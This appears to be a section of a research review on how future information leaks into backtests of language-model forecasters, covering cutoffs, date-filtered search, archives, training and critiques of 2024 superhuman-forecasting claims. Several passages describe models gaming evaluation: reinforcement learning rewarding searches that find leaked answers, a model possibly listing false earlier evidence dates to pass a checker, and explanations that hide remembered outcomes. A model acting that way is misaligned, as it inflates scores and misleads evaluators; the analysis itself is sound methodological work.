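Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model's answers about later events are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues argue that these dates are too imprecise to separate training data from test questions. A date may cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Further training on newer material, such as users' preferences between answers, can add a little information from after the cutoff.

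Some developers report vague training cutoffs or none. When Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen3 for its cutoff, the answers varied but were most often October 2023 or June 2024, although its weights were released in April 2025. For the newer Qwen3.5-35B, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had only a cutoff year, without a month, in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

A model whose weights are clean can still get later facts from its system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation in its app. Anthropic's prompt for the Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A researcher who ran a backtest through the app would have given the model that fact with every question.

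Paleka and colleagues also tested whether a model had information from after its stated cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a line to the system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. The governments did not announce the meeting until November 8.

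This looks like a leak, but Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm it. In October, newspapers were already discussing a possible visit, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. An unexpected event, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive two days later, would make a better test. The example shows that a model's denial is poor evidence, since changing one line of the prompt reversed it.

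### Release dates, buffers and dated text

A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, but it leaves even fewer usable questions. Developers rarely change the weights of a released version, and they can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies can't contain information about later events.

One compromise is to wait a few months after the stated cutoff, which Paleka and colleagues consider prudent and think may be enough in practice. But such a buffer now often ends near the release date anyway.

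Ye and colleagues applied the release-date rule to the model they trained. For the models they compared it with, they accepted either a release date or a stated cutoff before the test period. This weaker rule could only have helped the comparison models, so it doesn't undermine the claims about ALPHABET.

The strictest safeguard is to train a model from scratch on text published before a chosen date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this with the ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT series in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar family, with each model's cutoff year in its name. Its developers also took dates into account in instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

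These models are still small. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have 4 billion weights and learned from up to a trillion tokens. They approach Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, but LLaMA-7B dates from 2023. GLM-4.5-Air, the starting point for ALPHABET, has 106 billion weights. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He and colleagues therefore offer the accuracy of their later chat models as a conservative lower bound on how accurately language models can forecast.

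For some tasks, the bound may be close to the true value. When He and colleagues used ChronoBERT to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news, its risk-adjusted returns were comparable to those of the best models trained on all dates. They concluded that the bias from knowing the future was modest. However, predicting a company's stock return from today's news depends less on recall than predicting who will win an election.

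Training only on text dated before a cutoff doesn't keep out all later material either. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that could identify the US president of 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from the scans.

### Leaks that training creates

Training on resolved questions gives a model information about the future even if it starts with none. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains first on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries. The model learns the election winner's name from the first reward. Since that person almost certainly won a primary, the model can earn the second reward by remembering the name.

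Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practices forecasting only a short way ahead, because by the time it reaches a question about May, it has already learned outcomes from April. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalizes memorization, but they don't have one.

Chandak and colleagues got similar results whether they sorted or shuffled the training questions. This is reassuring, but the comparison could show only whether shuffling harmed what the model learned. Neither order could leak the validation answers, because the validation questions came from articles published in July 2025, after all the training questions had resolved.

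Sorting also protects only the first pass through the data. OpenForecaster made five passes, so from the second pass on, the model had already trained on every outcome, whether or not the questions were sorted. If the comparison runs also made several passes, they were unlikely to show a difference between the two orders.

ALPHABET's training has the same weakness in a stronger form, because it asks about one event on several dates. After earning a reward for its March forecast, the model could remember the outcome and use it for the January forecast. Some of the training reward may therefore have come from recall. But the training must also have taught something besides memorization, since the model trained on several dates also did better on later events than the model trained on one date.

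### Three training runs compared

Leaks within the training set make training less effective, but they can't inflate a test score if every test question comes after the training questions. Two of the runs described earlier meet this condition, but Mantic's does not.

| Run | Weights released | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster-8B | April 2025 | January 2024 – April 2025 | May – August 2025 |
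| ALPHABET | July 2025 | August 2025 – February 2026 | March – May 2026 |
| Mantic's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | August 2024 – December 2025 | April – June 2025 |

OpenForecaster's training questions predate the release of its starting model, Qwen3, whose weights may already have contained some of the answers. That could have rewarded recall during training but could not have helped on the test. Ye and colleagues drew their validation events from January and February 2026, overlapping with the training period. They used these events to choose settings and the final version of the model, so the overlap may have led to a worse choice, but it didn't contaminate the test.

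In its post for Thinking Machines, Mantic says the model's cutoff came before the training questions and that the test questions were "unseen". Neither statement accounts for the overlap, which Mantic never mentions in the post.

A training question could have leaked the answer to an earlier test question. Suppose a test question asks whether a minister will resign by June 30, 2025, and a training question from October 2025 asks whether the minister's successor will survive a confidence vote. The research summary for the training question names the successor. Training adjusts the weights only for text the model writes, but the model's reasoning repeats facts from the summary, so those facts can enter the weights.

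The overlap could have inflated the trained model's results, including its 7-point gain and its narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro, but it can't have affected the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, the untrained model or the other general models.

The version without research summaries or scenario tools gained 3 points. If it trained on the same questions, any outcomes it memorized from the rewards should have helped it too, so memorizing them probably added 3 points or less. But this version never read the summaries from late 2025, so its gain doesn't show how much leaked through them.

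Mantic could settle most of this by retraining on questions that resolved before April 2025. The test would still depend on the starting model's stated cutoff, because OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after the test quarter ended.

### Comparing scores on either side of the cutoff

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the earlier scores are better, researchers suspect memorization. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so it should have found no sign of leakage. They compared the earlier half of these questions with the later half. To allow for difficulty, they measured how much better each forecast's Brier score was than the crowd's on the same question.

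Four of the five models still failed the check, with gaps of up to 0.061. Memory of the outcomes can't explain this. A model's background information is fresher for the weeks just after its cutoff than for the following year, so its forecasts get worse for events further past the cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. Testing it on more questions won't narrow that range, so a researcher needs outside information about how well the model would have done without leakage.

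A control model that can't have seen the answers can help separate leakage from the ordinary decline in accuracy as a model's knowledge ages. Suppose the tested model scores 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it, where lower is better, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same questions. The control's gap of 0.04 reflects ordinary aging, so the remaining 0.02 of the tested model's gap is attributed to leakage, and its leakage-adjusted score is 0.17. The control need not be as strong as the tested model, but its accuracy must decline with time in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a much weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the control, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched control showed no significant leakage.

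The other approach looks for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff. Accuracy without leakage should change gradually over time, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a jump there suggests leakage. This measures leakage only near the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie warn against using it to correct a whole backtest.

Partial memories matter more than one might expect. Suppose an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. A faint memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the benefit of remembering the answer perfectly. In general, if b is the honest Brier score and w is the fraction of the distance moved, the gain is

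b × w(2 − w)

Remembering the outcome improves a forecast's score most when the outcome is surprising, because an honest forecaster would have scored badly on it. An honest 90% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.01, so remembering the outcome perfectly could improve that score by at most 0.01.

### Planting a leak to test the method

Zhang and Stadie checked their estimates by creating leaks of known size. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens, except that one copy's news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed. They randomly varied the number of documents for each of 988 questions.

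The two copies forecast equally well with no documents. One document per question improved the Brier score of the copy with the outcomes by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Even the smallest gain is about three times the AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.003 over the superforecasters.

The jump at the cutoff also appeared where it should, at 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the clean one. But it overstated the true gain, which averaged 0.024 per question, partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were No. The leaky copy learned to lean toward No, which made its forecasts worse on later questions and widened the gap.

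On real models, the method found one clear jump, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with live forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its cutoff than just after, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after. In a comparison with two other companies' models, the jump was 0.034 and not significant, possibly because those models' cutoffs came only a month later and they had seen some of the same outcomes.

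Five other models had better scores before the boundary date, but no significant leakage remained after adjustment. These results don't rule out leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only leaks above about 0.05 to 0.1. They would probably miss a leak as large as the one from 16 planted documents per question.

### Changing the date in the prompt

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for leakage without using later questions. They gave a model the latest figures for US interest rates, inflation and economic growth and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the real date of the figures, such as May 15, 2005, and told the model to ignore everything after May 15, 2002 except those figures. The other prompt had the same figures and instruction but claimed that the date was February 15, 2030. If the model obeys, it has the same usable information in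 both cases and should make the same forecasts.

The test covered 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 100 forecasts collected for each prompt. All three models failed it, and the differences were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

The figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Given the real date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower rates, inflation and growth. When the date was changed to 2030, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its recession forecast with a sensible argument that mentioned no later events, so its explanation alone would have given readers little reason to suspect a leak.

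A failed test doesn't prove leakage, because a model might react to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for different future dates up to 2035. The forecasts varied, and Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but for most periods these differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. A model could also misread the instruction and treat the forecast date as the cutoff.

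To remove that ambiguity, a second test used the real forecast date as the cutoff, and the models failed again. This test can't separate knowledge of the future from background knowledge of the period, but one answer clearly drew on the future. When asked to forecast inflation as of August 2008, Qwen3 cited the collapse of oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

### Does telling a model to forget work?

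The fake-date tests show that forecasts change when a model may be remembering, but not how much remembering improves its score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. They told the models to use only information from before January 1, 2023.

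The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%, probably because the models' training data contains far more about elections and wars than about company results. Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference.

The two groups of questions were about equally hard for people. Metaculus users' early forecasts had a Brier score of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Even with the instruction, the difference was still 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

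Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff came after that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before it, scored 0.204. Following Zhang and Stadie's argument about fresher background, DeepSeek-V3.2's training data may have covered more of the months before each event without including the outcome. Either way, the model violated the instruction to use nothing from after 2022.

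*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) used three kinds of question to test instructions that tell a model to ignore anything after a given date. According to *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), these instructions worked fairly well when a question asked directly for a later fact, but much worse when a later event only influenced the answer. To forecast 2020 airline profits without hindsight, for example, a model would have to ignore all of the pandemic's effects on them. Instructions can reduce leakage, but they can't make a backtest on events from before the model's training cutoff trustworthy.

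### Auditing the reasoning claim by claim

Another approach is to check what the model writes. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation into single factual claims, looked up when each became public, and reran the model with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one affected the forecast. If three claims account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the total influence and only the second became public after the forecast date, the leaked share is 30%.

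They also built a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, that uses such checks to block leaks. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with an explanation. A supervisor then removes any claim that was not yet public on the forecast date. If it removes any, the model searches again and the supervisor checks the new draft. Finally, a model makes the forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

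The test used 2,769 yes/no questions. The table covers the 1,942 that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models.

| Method | Leaked share, Qwen3.5-35B | Leaked share, Kimi-K2.5 | Leaked share, Claude Sonnet 4 | Brier score, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.195 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.201 |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 0.146 |
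| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.161 |

The weights could not contain the answers to the 827 questions that resolved after all the cutoffs. On these questions, the instruction alone gave a leaked share of 0.2% to 0.6%, so the audit rarely flags clean reasoning. Date-filtered search gave 17% to 19%, so most of that leakage must have come through the search results.

TimeSPEC cut the leaked share by 83% to 89% compared with date-filtered search and worsened the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.015. Its last step still runs on a language model that may have the outcome in its weights, so Zhang, Chen and Stadie's claim that this step stops unchecked knowledge from influencing the forecast is too strong. If the outcome is in the weights, the model can also select true, properly dated claims that point toward it.

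Li and colleagues found that a model's explanation can be free of leaked information even when its forecast is not. In their audit, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no information from after the cutoff, and people who rechecked a sample of 36 explanations agreed with the audit 94% of the time. Yet the same models scored 0.097 better on questions whose answers could be in their weights. Auditing explanations catches the leaks that a model writes down, so it works better on facts copied from a search result than on remembered facts that only shift its forecast.

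## How does the future get in through search?

A model with clean weights can still find the answer online, as the audit by Zhang, Chen and Stadie showed.

Most backtests rely on the date limit of an ordinary search engine. A Google query with "before:2021-11-11" should return only pages from before that day. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using the day each question opened as the limit. They collected about 100 pages per question, and a language model scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

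| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the limit | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a major leak on at least one page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer on at least one page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The language model agreed with human readers' scores on 76% of 134 pages and was usually close on the rest, so these figures are approximate. An agent that reads three pages per question would also encounter far fewer leaks than one that reads 100. On Google, the share of pages with later information fell from 46% for questions opened in 2021 to 27% for those opened in 2025, probably because newer pages have had less time to change.

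### What a date limit misses

A search engine attaches one date to each address, but the page at that address can change. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches through 2023. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices. The address is old, but the table runs up to the present, so it includes the price a forecasting question asks about.

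The text around an article can leak later information too. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose main text had no later information, but the website had added a list of related stories next to it, including one about a launch in December 2023. Reader comments and advertisements can cause the same problem.

Sometimes a search result's date is wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated January 14, 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't solve this. El Lahib and colleagues found a page with a "last updated" date in 2020 whose text mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023.

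Other search engines have the same fault. While building FutureSim, Goel and colleagues had an agent forecast, as of January 30, 2026, which country would win silver in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics that February. The search engine Brave returned a fan wiki page dated January 9 that listed all three medalists, including the German who came second.

A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflicts from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so the answer had to be No. A filter that only checks for explicit statements of the answer would let this page through.

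### Rankings learned from later events

The order of search results can leak information even when every page is old and unchanged. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020. Apart from one misdated page, the top results included an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became strongly linked to US politics only on January 6, 2021, when a crowd attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 ranked the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently, though it became world famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

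Paleka and colleagues offer the strong hypothesis that Google ranks old pages with its current system, which has learned from later events. It remains a hypothesis because nobody outside Google can rerun the 2018 ranking for comparison. If it is right, Google would show an agent answering a 2018 question about risks to the Chinese economy pages about a virus laboratory, though nothing known in 2018 gave a reason to show them.

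Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, measured a similar effect in dataset search software. They replayed past searches on the same frozen collection and changed only the software's stored memory of how people had used it. When the memory included later use, the share of relevant items the software found rose by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points. A forecasting agent that keeps notes or cached results from later questions could gain in the same way.

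To keep the ranking of search results from leaking the future, a system can rank pages by matching words or use an embedding model that finished training before the test period. Goel and colleagues chose an embedding model from mid-2025 for a test that starts in January 2026. Paleka and colleagues warn that such methods may return much worse results than a modern search engine.

### How much a leak is worth

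El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast each question several times with different pages.

| Pages given to the model | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks or the answer | 0.108 |

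These are the worst cases. An ordinary backtest would gain less, because the leaked pages would normally be mixed with dozens of clean ones. But small gains matter when the best systems' scores are so close. If one question in 20 had a leak of this size, the average score would improve by about 0.007, twice the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters.

### Why deleting suspicious pages biases the test

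A language model can read each page and delete those with later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can make a forecaster look better than it is, because the original version of a deleted page may have pointed to the wrong answer.

Suppose ten articles appear before an election, and seven of them favor candidate A. Candidate B wins, and editors add a note about the upset to four of the articles favoring A. The filter deletes those four, so the forecaster sees three articles for each side and gives B a 50% chance. With all ten, it might have given B only 30%. Its Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, although the forecaster is no more skilled. The bias disappears if editors update the articles on both sides equally often, but they may have more reason to correct the ones that were wrong.

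A filter that has the answer can cause the opposite bias. Agentic Time Machine, the system of Chai and colleagues, gives its filter the correct answer and tells it to remove anything that states or strongly implies it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that this filter withheld a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. In the election example, it might remove the three articles that favored B and leave the seven that favored A. The forecaster would then look worse than it is. In training, an agent could learn that the side with no supporting articles tends to win.

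Error messages can also leak information about the future. In the search environment of Afifi and colleagues, an agent that opens a blocked page receives the error "page rejected by leak filter". This suggests that the page contains later information, which is a weak hint that the event in question happened. Wang and colleagues avoid this by returning the same error for every page the agent can't open.

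### What a leak teaches in training

A leak inflates the score in a test, but in training it also changes the model. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more likely, including the search query that found the leak.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and seven of them end with a forecast of 30%. The eighth finds either a good article that justifies 45% or a page that gives away the answer. With the Brier reward, GRPO gives the eighth attempt these advantages:

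| Eighth attempt | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average at a true chance of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a good article, says 45% | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Finds the answer, says 98% or 2% | +0.43 | +0.08 | +0.24 |

In this example, good research loses more often than it wins, and its average advantage is small. Finding the answer wins every time, and its average advantage is 12 times as large. Even if each attempt has only a 5% chance of finding a leak, there is a 34% chance that at least one attempt in a group of eight will find one.

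A model trained this way would learn to look for pages that people keep updating, such as wikis and result trackers, and to trust any outcome it finds there. It would also do well in a backtest that uses the same search tool, so the problem might show up only in a live test, where no page contains the outcome yet.

Nobody appears to have documented a forecaster that learned to look for leaks. Afifi and colleagues trained their agent with live web search, and their results suggest that it didn't learn to do this. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and lines of text with late dates, and had Claude Haiku, a small model, judge each remaining result. Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labeled examples, but that doesn't show how many leaks got through in real searches. The trained agent's behavior is better evidence. It searched less than before training, and its score of 0.254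 was worse than always answering 50%, which would be very unlikely if it had often found the answers.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy reported a small leak of a different kind. The training target was the market price, and 8 of 1,024 search summaries (0.8%) contained that price or a figure close to it. The trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3 on the log score. For the leak alone to produce even a gap of 0.2, each leaked summary would have had to improve its forecast's score by about 25, which is far more than is realistic. Levy also argues that Claude saw the same summaries, but this is a weaker defense because only the trained models were rewarded for using them.

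*TEMPO* (2026) presents a method for training models to respect a date limit. The model lists each piece of evidence with its source date, and a checker compares every date with the forecast date. Accuracy counts toward training only when no attempt in the group uses evidence from after the forecast date. If each attempt has a 10% chance of leaking, only 43% of groups of eight have no leaks. At 1%, 92% have none. The model therefore has to stop leaking before it can gain much from accurate forecasts. The checker would need its own source of dates, because otherwise the model could learn to list false, earlier ones.

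### Filters on the live web

Kevin Murphy's BLF, the forecasting method that records and revises its own probabilities, uses four layers of protection in backtests. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes them:

1. Brave returns only pages dated before the forecast date.
2. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each result and drops those with later information.
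3. Data tools, such as the one for share prices, return no observations from after the forecast date.
4. The agent cannot open addresses in the question or its resolution criteria, since those pages may show the outcome.

To measure how many leaks got past Brave's date limit, Murphy had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check 2,272 saved results from one set of questions. Grok flagged 341 of them, about 15%, as leaks. Gemini had removed 320 of those 341, but it had also removed 577 results that Grok classified as clean, so nearly two thirds of the results Gemini removed may have been legitimate. One was a page about the usual June weather in Dijon, which Gemini misclassified as a report on June 2025.

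Grok flagged 1.5% of the results that the agent saw, but these were spread across 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the agent had searched the web. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 100 pages at this rate would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one. The audit checked only whether leaked pages reached the agent, and many may have had no effect on its forecasts. Grok also makes mistakes, so the 1.5% is one small model's estimate of another's errors.

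Murphy's third layer can miss revised data. A tool that returns only figures for 2000 may still return versions that were corrected later. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, later changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original figures.

Wang and colleagues built FABench, a set of 287 questions with a forecast date of July 1, 2026. Their reviewer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decides whether a page was public before that date without seeing the question or the answer. It first removes sidebars and live widgets so that an old article isn't withheld because of them. If the rest contains later information or its date remains unclear, the agent doesn't get the page. The reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, close to the share of leaks in Murphy's results. The reviews cost about $1,200 in total.

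When the same reviewer checked 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found 14 (0.5%) that it should not have let through. The true rate is probably higher, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Comparing forecast scores gives a more useful limit on the effect of leaks. Eight models forecast the questions once with the screened web and once with a frozen archive. All eight scored better with the screened web, but by at most 1.5 points on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50. Even if leaks caused the whole difference, their effect would be small.

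### Frozen archives and replays

An archive avoids most of these problems because it stores a copy of each page on a known day. Common Crawl News, which also supplied the articles for OpenForesight, continuously copies news sites. FutureSim starts with about 7.12 million Common Crawl News articles and adds about 244,000 more over 88 simulated days. Its agents have no internet access, and each simulated morning FutureSim adds that day's articles to the folder they can read.

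The archive in FABench holds 20.1 million English news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood just before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues state that the archive can't leak, which is true of the text of the pages. But they chose the Wikipedia articles by listing the people and topics in each question and its sources, and they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions. If a source named the winner, the presence of the winner's article could be a faint clue.

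According to *Backtesting with LLMs*, FutureSearch's agents research each question on the day it is asked, while it is still open, and save 10,000 to 20,000 URLs with their contents. FutureSearch trains its forecasting agents on this store, which holds about 15 million URLs for 1,500 questions. But its search tool takes the order of results from live Google and then drops pages that are not in the store, so later events can still affect the ranking the agent sees.

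*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 through January 2026. Each has an exact creation time, and the database returns nothing created after the forecast date. The archive keeps its original copy, so later edits can't get in.

| Method | Cost | How later information could still enter | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers on live search (BLF) | Calls to a small model for every set of results | 1.5% of results shown to the agent | About 30% of clean results |
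| Review by date alone (FABench) | About $1,200 for all runs | About 0.5% of pages | Pages without a clear date |
| News archive (FutureSim) | One GPU to run the search | Wrong dates in the archive | Social media and outlets that block the archive |
| Pages saved in advance (FutureSearch) | 10,000 to 20,000 addresses per question | Ranking by live Google | Pages that nobody saved at the time |
| Reddit archive (Hindcast) | Storing 18.3 million posts and comments | Choice of questions | News sites and official documents |

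Filters on the live web can't recover pages that have disappeared since the forecast date. Chai and colleagues found that some sources had been deleted or moved behind paywalls. News archives are missing Reuters and the Associated Press, and crawlers can't read most subscription articles. The loss depends on the subject. In FABench, adding the screened web to the archive helped most on technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on company or regulator websites, but made little difference on finance and economics. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5's forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister lagged behind the market, which Goel and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of social media posts.

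The choice of questions can leak the future even when the archive contains nothing from after the forecast date. Ye, Dineen and colleagues kept only markets for which the Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. They wanted the archive to contain useful evidence, but this filter also removed the events that surprised Reddit users. A model that repeats the majority view will therefore do better on the 216 remaining markets than it would in real forecasting. Search improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models on this set, by up to 0.055, and some of that gain probably comes from the selection.

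Xu et al. note that researchers still need to check whether replay scores agree with live scores. Chai and colleagues made one such check by comparing offline scores from 11 runs with the same systems' live FutureX scores, and found a correlation of 0.92. But the 11 runs came from only five systems, three of which they ran three times each, and all five live scores came from the same week. Four of the five systems also used the same model, GPT-5.4. The result shows that the replay can separate strong systems from weak ones, but not that it can rank two systems with similar scores.

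## Did the claims of superhuman forecasting from 2024 hold up?

In 2024, three groups of researchers reported that language models could forecast about as well as crowds of people. Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system came close to the crowd on average and beat it in some settings. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) found no statistical difference between the median of 12 models and a human crowd. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the strongest claim. It introduced a bot called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman, and the team titled its technical report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

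| Study | Questions | Test | Human yardstick | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | Backtest | Crowd forecasts on five platforms | Brier score 0.179 | Brier score 0.149 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | Live | Median forecast in a Metaculus tournament | Brier score 0.20 | Brier score 0.19 |
| Phan and colleagues | 177 | Backtest | Metaculus crowd | 87.7% accuracy | 87.0% accuracy |

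### Beating a crowd that was unsure

The crowd's Brier score was better than that of Halawi and colleagues' system by 0.030 overall, and their paper treats a difference above 0.02 as large. Their claim to surpass the crowd depends on choosing which questions to answer. On a separate set of validation questions, the system had done relatively well when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, when the forecast date was early, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. On test questions that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so neither showed much skill on these questions.

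Choosing the conditions on separate questions was good practice, and it showed how much such a lead can shrink. When the crowd was unsure, the system led by 0.047 on the validation questions but by only 0.002 on the test questions. Halawi and colleagues call the lead of 0.007 under all three conditions significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two. They also say their standard errors are probably too small, because forecasts of one question on several dates are not independent.

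### Thirty-one questions

Schoenegger and colleagues avoided leakage by asking the models about questions that had opened within the previous 48 hours. They recorded the human median at about the same time, so neither side had the advantage of later information. In the tournament, 925 people made at least one forecast, but the median from a question's first two days reflects far fewer people.

The main problem is that the test had too few questions. Scores varied so much between questions that the difference between the model and human crowds has a standard error of about 0.04. The models could have been anywhere from 0.09 worse than the people to 0.07 better. The same test would need about 220 questions to detect a gap as large as the one Halawi and colleagues found.

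Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance. They concluded that the two scores differed by less than 0.081, but acknowledged that this range was quite wide. Their co-authors included Philip Tetlock, who helped recruit the original superforecasters. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published in September 2024, points out that the human crowd, which scored 0.19, would by this standard count as equivalent to someone who answers 50% to everything. Superforecasters, whose combined forecasts scored 0.146 in one comparison, would count as equivalent to the ordinary participants, who scored 0.195.

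The results also don't show that combining the models helped. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both the combined models and the human crowd, though with 31 questions this could easily be luck. The journal version of *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* appeared two months after FutureSearch's critique, and its abstract still describes the two crowds as "statistically indistinguishable". That is correct, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence of equal skill.

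*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tried a similar approach with 15 newer models on 254 resolved questions from Manifold. The models had no search, so Douven compared them with the market price at each model's knowledge cutoff. They were still substantially less accurate than the market. The advantage of the large commercial models over small ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, probably because the large models had remembered some outcomes of the other questions. Some of the lost advantage may have come from fresher background knowledge.

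### The bot called superhuman

FiveThirtyNine prompted GPT-4o to write search queries, summarize the articles it found, and list and weigh reasons for and against the event. The model then corrected for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories and gave a probability. Phan and colleagues argued that the bot was superhuman because it did as well as a crowd, and crowds are mostly superhuman.

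The bot's lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one question out of 177. With 177 questions, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the stated margin of 1.4 points probably covers only the variation between repeated runs.

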